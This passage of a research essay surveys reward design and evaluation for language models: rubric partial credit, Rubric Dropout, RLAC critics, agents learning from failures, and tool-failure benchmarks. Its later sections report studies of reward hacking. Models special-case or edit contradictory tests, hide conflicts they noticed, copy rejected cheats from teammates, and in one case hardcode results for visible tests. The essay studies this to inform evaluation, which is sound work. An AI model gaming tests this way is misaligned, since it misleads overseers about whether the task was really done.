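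The harm also varies by subject. On a common set of four criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition, the weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing, an improvement that remains unexplained. One reason for the variation may be that the criteria are easier to satisfy in some subjects. Before any training, the researchers added the name of a checklist item to existing answers without discussing it. In medicine, this raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. In science, where a criterion might require a particular derivation, naming an item did not raise the reward.

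### Repairing partial credit

Two other methods keep the sum and try to make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each training step. All attempts in a group are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organized" earns reward only on steps that include that criterion.

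They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check progress on separate benchmarks. In ordinary training on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
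|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Without dropout, the science score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 points when half the criteria were removed. In medicine, the peaks with and without dropout are nearly the same, so a trainer who stopped at the peak would gain almost nothing from dropout. But finding the peak takes a better judge than the one used for training, and Yang and colleagues report that theirs costs about 20 times as much. They ran each setting only once.

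Dropout also doesn't make the vital criterion compulsory. If it removes three of the six chest-pain criteria, it removes the ambulance criterion half the time, and on those steps the five tips earn full marks.

To address the judge's mistakes, MetaRubric has the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. In the stent example, a judge might still give 0.9 for satisfaction, but the answer doesn't ask where the patient lives, so the second score, and therefore the credit, should be 0. Removing one mistaken award can turn an attempt's advantage from positive to negative, so that training discourages the attempt instead of reinforcing it.

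Fan and Yoon report that their method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6 to 20 percentage points over GRPO with a fixed judge, depending on the model. The gain on HealthBench's hardest questions was about 3 points. These figures are for the whole method, which also revises the rubric during training, lowers the reward for padded answers and checks whether a small model can extract the right facts from the answer. They are good evidence that a more careful reward helps, but much of that care goes into limiting how much partial scores can add up to.

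### Naming one likely failure

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the summed score with a check of a single claim. The model writes an answer, such as a short biography, and a second model, the critic, picks one claim that is probably false. An outside checker compares that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the answer earns 0 and the critic earns 1; otherwise the scores are reversed. Both models learn from the results, so the critic has to keep finding new weaknesses.

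The idea rests on a simple identity. An answer meets every criterion exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

all criteria met = minimum over c of R(answer, c)

where R is 1 if the answer meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect critic would always find a failure if there was one, and the reward would then be fully binary. A critic that picked claims at random would give an answer with 80 per cent true claims an average reward of 0.8, which is ordinary partial credit. RLAC falls somewhere in between, and moves towards the binary reward as its critic improves.

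The table shows results for Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies. The method in the second row is the closest to a full rubric, because it checks every claim and ranks answers higher when a larger share of their claims is true.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Every claim checked (FactTune-FS) | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
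| One suspect claim at a time (RLAC) | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate with less than a fifth of the checks, but the test covered only 50 people. The claims in it were also equally important, and a program could look them up. Medical advice would be harder, because a critic would need a trustworthy way to confirm that an omission matters.

A model can game this binary reward too if it can predict what the grader will look for. When Wu and colleagues kept the critic fixed while training a smaller model, the share of true claims was high (0.825), but the model had learned to say less. It made 17.8 true claims per biography, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with a critic that kept learning.

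RLAC comes close to reason-only feedback for open-ended tasks. The critic identifies what is wrong without giving a correction, and the answer gets no partial credit for its other merits. But the model learns only from the resulting 0 or 1, never from the critic's statement. The experiment therefore supports using a specific reason to decide the reward, but it doesn't test whether the model learns from reading that reason. A trainer could use RLAC to test the full reason-only policy on tasks without a test suite by showing the confirmed error to a self-teacher, as SDPO does with error messages, or by including it in the prompt for a second attempt.

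## What should an evaluation tell the model it is testing?

Feedback changes what an evaluation measures. A single attempt with no feedback measures what a model can do unaided. If the grader states the reason for failure and allows a retry, the score also depends on how well the model uses criticism. If the grader adds a hint, the score depends on the hint too, so scores from evaluations with different hints aren't comparable.

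A second attempt can also raise the score without any message, as Yao's fresh attempts did. The first score doesn't show how large that gain will be. A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving each Countdown puzzle solves, on average, 36 per cent of them in two independent attempts (1 − 0.8²). A model that always solves the easiest fifth of the puzzles and never solves the rest has the same first score but gains nothing from a second attempt.

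### Repairing a task and learning from it

An evaluator can check whether a model has learned something general from a failure by testing it on a different task. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents this way while keeping their weights fixed. After a failure, the agent writes lessons into a store of text, such as a memory or a list of instructions, and reads them during later tasks. For each model, the researchers chose tasks it had failed three times in a row and let it learn only from failed attempts.

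In the blind condition, the agents saw the results of their actions, including software errors, but not whether they had completed the task. In the open condition, they also saw the official grader's report, which differed between the four environments:

| Environment | Task | What the grader's report added |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text game | Which parts of the goal the agent had met |
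| τ²-Bench-Verified | Customer service | Which expected actions were missing or wrong |
| WebArena-Verified | Using four websites | Which requirements the agent had failed, and the expected type of response |
| WebShop | Buying a product that fits a request | Separate scores for product type, attributes, options and price |

The ALFWorld report comes close to giving only the reason for failure. The customer-service report could reveal much more. In one case, it listed the customer's new address and the code of the replacement item, so the agent only had to copy them.

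After each update to its lessons, the agent retried the failed tasks once. In the blind condition, it solved between 3.5 and 15.4 per cent of them on the four websites. The table shows results on unseen tasks from some of the same blind runs. The WebShop figures are average scores with partial credit, and the others are success rates.

| Model | Environment | Before learning (%) | After learning (%) |
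|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | WebArena, forum | 25.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | WebArena, forum | 55.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | WebArena, shop administration | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | WebShop | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | WebShop | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | WebShop | 21.6 | 32.2 |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B repaired 11.1 per cent of its failed forum tasks but got slightly worse at new ones. The drop was only two tasks on a 27-task test, but most of the other configurations on the websites also ended at or below their starting point. Some of the repairs may also be due to luck, since a model can fail a task several times in a row and still be able to solve it.

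Part of the problem is that the agents often misunderstood why they had failed. One agent had to examine a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there, and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. This agent was in the blind condition, so it had not been told that it had failed, and it recorded its exhaustive search as a successful strategy.

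When the researchers kept only lessons that people had checked and found correct, the agents repaired somewhat more of the old tasks in all five configurations tested. But in four of the five, they still did no better on unseen tasks than agents with no lessons, because the lessons were too closely tied to the details of the original task.

Access to the grader's reports improved results on unseen tasks only slightly. Learning from successful attempts helped much more, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because those attempts came from tasks the model could already solve. The safer conclusion is that evaluators should score repaired tasks and new tasks separately, because a model can appear to learn well on repaired tasks yet show no improvement on new ones.

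### When the reason is clear but the alternative is hard to find

Sometimes the reason for failure is obvious and has nothing to do with the agent's mistakes. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 830 questions and a library of 4,450 functions for looking up the answers. At least two separate sets of functions could answer each question. The researchers disabled a function when the agent tried to use it and returned a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

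| Model | Accuracy, all functions working (%) | Accuracy, function disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 |

The message states the reason plainly and even advises the agent to look elsewhere, yet accuracy fell by 19 to 30 points. In 53 to 66 per cent of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When the prompt contained just the three relevant functions, Qwen2.5 lost very little accuracy after one of them failed. So the agents may have understood the message but lacked a good way to find the alternative, which is also the limitation of a bare reason in training.

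Newer models still have trouble with faulty tools. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 1,106 tasks that could still be solved even though tools failed or behaved unexpectedly. GPT-5.4 solved 45.3 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent for GPT-4o. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3 per cent. Hints about how to recover helped models solve many of the tasks they had failed, while extra rounds of reasoning helped less. A score obtained with those hints would measure how well the model carries out a recovery after someone else has diagnosed the fault.

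An explicit error message also spares the model some of the diagnosis. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults into the tools of six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8 per cent. (They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials with no injected fault, partly because the environments produce errors of their own.) An evaluation that announces every fault therefore doesn't test whether the model can notice one by itself, which is one of the harder parts of using tools.

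In Kraishan's results, a stated reason may also have misled the agents. Two undisturbed runs of the same task ended in the same state 63.3 per cent of the time. Agents reached the expected state about as often after a timeout, a renamed parameter or a wrong value, but only 39.9 per cent of the time after a message that a tool was unavailable. Each fault occurred only once, and later calls worked normally. Perhaps the agents believed the message and didn't try the tool again.

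### Do detailed failure reports invite cheating?

A failure report reveals something about what the grader checks, and a model can use this to pass the check without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by changing the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, the specification might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. The model was instructed to follow the specification, so any program that passed must have cheated, for instance by treating 7 as a special case.

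The table shows cheating rates on tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of bugs in real software, with contradictory pairs of tests added.

| Change to the evaluation | Model | Before the change (%) | After the change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several submissions, with feedback on failed tests | Average of all models | 33 | 38 |
| Looser instructions | GPT-5 | 54 | 66 |
| Looser instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | 55 |
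| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 | 54 | 9 |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | o3 | 49 | 12 |

Feedback raised cheating by 5 percentage points and honest success on the original tasks by 3, from 80 to 83 per cent. But the models that received feedback also got more submissions, which may explain part of both increases. Zhong and colleagues did not test models with several submissions and only a pass or fail verdict. That comparison would have shown how much the details in the feedback mattered.

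Access to the tests had a larger effect. Hiding them from the agent cut cheating almost to zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks. Read-only access restored that performance. It also stopped agents from editing the tests, which was Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating, but it didn't stop them from writing special cases for the tests.

The instructions mattered at least as much. On the impossible versions of LiveCodeBench problems, the strictest wording, which told GPT-5 to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, reduced its cheating from 92 to 1 per cent.

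Later experiments with newer models support the same conclusion. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks, each with one test that contradicted the specification. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. These three models recognized the conflict in their reasoning 95 per cent of the time but clearly disclosed it in only 27 per cent of attempts.

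However, Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and also told them that passing all the tests meant acceptance. Some of what they count as cheating may therefore be a model choosing between two incompatible instructions. When they added a sentence giving the specification priority, none of seven models cheated in 280 attempts.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence, it cheated in 4 of 68, although those agents belonged to teams, while the agents given the sentence worked alone.

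Vaid also found that a report of another agent's failure can spread a cheat. A reviewing model rejected nearly every cheat that agents submitted, but their teammates could still read the code. After seeing it, 59 of 172 agents also cheated. They had seen a method that worked on the faulty test, and the label "rejected" did not deter all of them. A failure report is therefore safer if it describes what was wrong without reproducing the code.

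None of these experiments varied only the amount of detail in the failure report. Their results suggest that the stated goal matters more than the amount of detail. They also suggest that an evaluator can reduce cheating by giving the specification priority and letting the model report a broken task. An evaluator who wants to measure a model's tendency to cheat should do neither, because either step may remove the differences between models.

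The final score should come from different tests than the ones that produce the feedback. In an extreme example from *SpecBench* (2026), an agent that had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, instead wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned a stored result. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built features that passed their own tests but didn't work together, which held-out tests also catch.

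### What partial credit does to a score

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and a policy document while new emails arrive. The grader checks an average of 27 points in each task's final result and gives both partial credit and a binary score.

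*RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, defines the two scores as

partial = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

where sᵢ is the score on task i, between 0 and 1, and N is the number of tasks. The table gives both for the same models. The last column is calculated from the other two and shows the average credit for each unfinished task.

| Model | Binary (%) | Partial (%) | Credit per unfinished task |
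|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3 | 41.5 | 0.36 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6 | 22.3 | 0.19 |

With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.8 scores more than two and a half times as high, though it completes no more tasks. Partial credit also changes the ranking, putting GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, which completes noticeably more tasks.

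OpenAI later reported 72.6 per cent for a newer model with partial scoring. The comparable figure is 54.8 per cent, which makes the gain about 18 points. Using the 20.6 per cent in the June paper instead would put the gain at 52 points. The partial score alone doesn't show how many tasks the newer model finished. It completed about 52 per cent if its unfinished tasks earned an average of 0.43, as Claude Opus 4.8's did, but only about 32 per cent if they averaged 0.6. The comparison also assumes that both results cover the same tasks, and not all results do. RSIAgent's, for example, cover only the 82 tasks that run offline.

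The binary score is more informative for someone deciding whether to hand over a whole job. An expense claim with the wrong amount may be worth nothing, or take more work to correct than to file from scratch. The partial score is more useful for comparing models on work that none of them can finish. The models that OSWorld 2.0 compares by task length all had a binary score of zero on tasks expected to take a person more than 163 minutes, so only partial credit could distinguish them.

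Partial credit also depends on what the checkpoints measure. The benchmark's designers describe a task that asks for the shortest walking route, but the grader checks only the places along the way, so a driving route through the same places would earn credit. A model trained on similar checkpoints could learn to collect the easy ones, as models did with rubrics. Its partial score would then rise faster than its ability to finish the work. Reporting partial and full-completion scores for the same run would show this gap.
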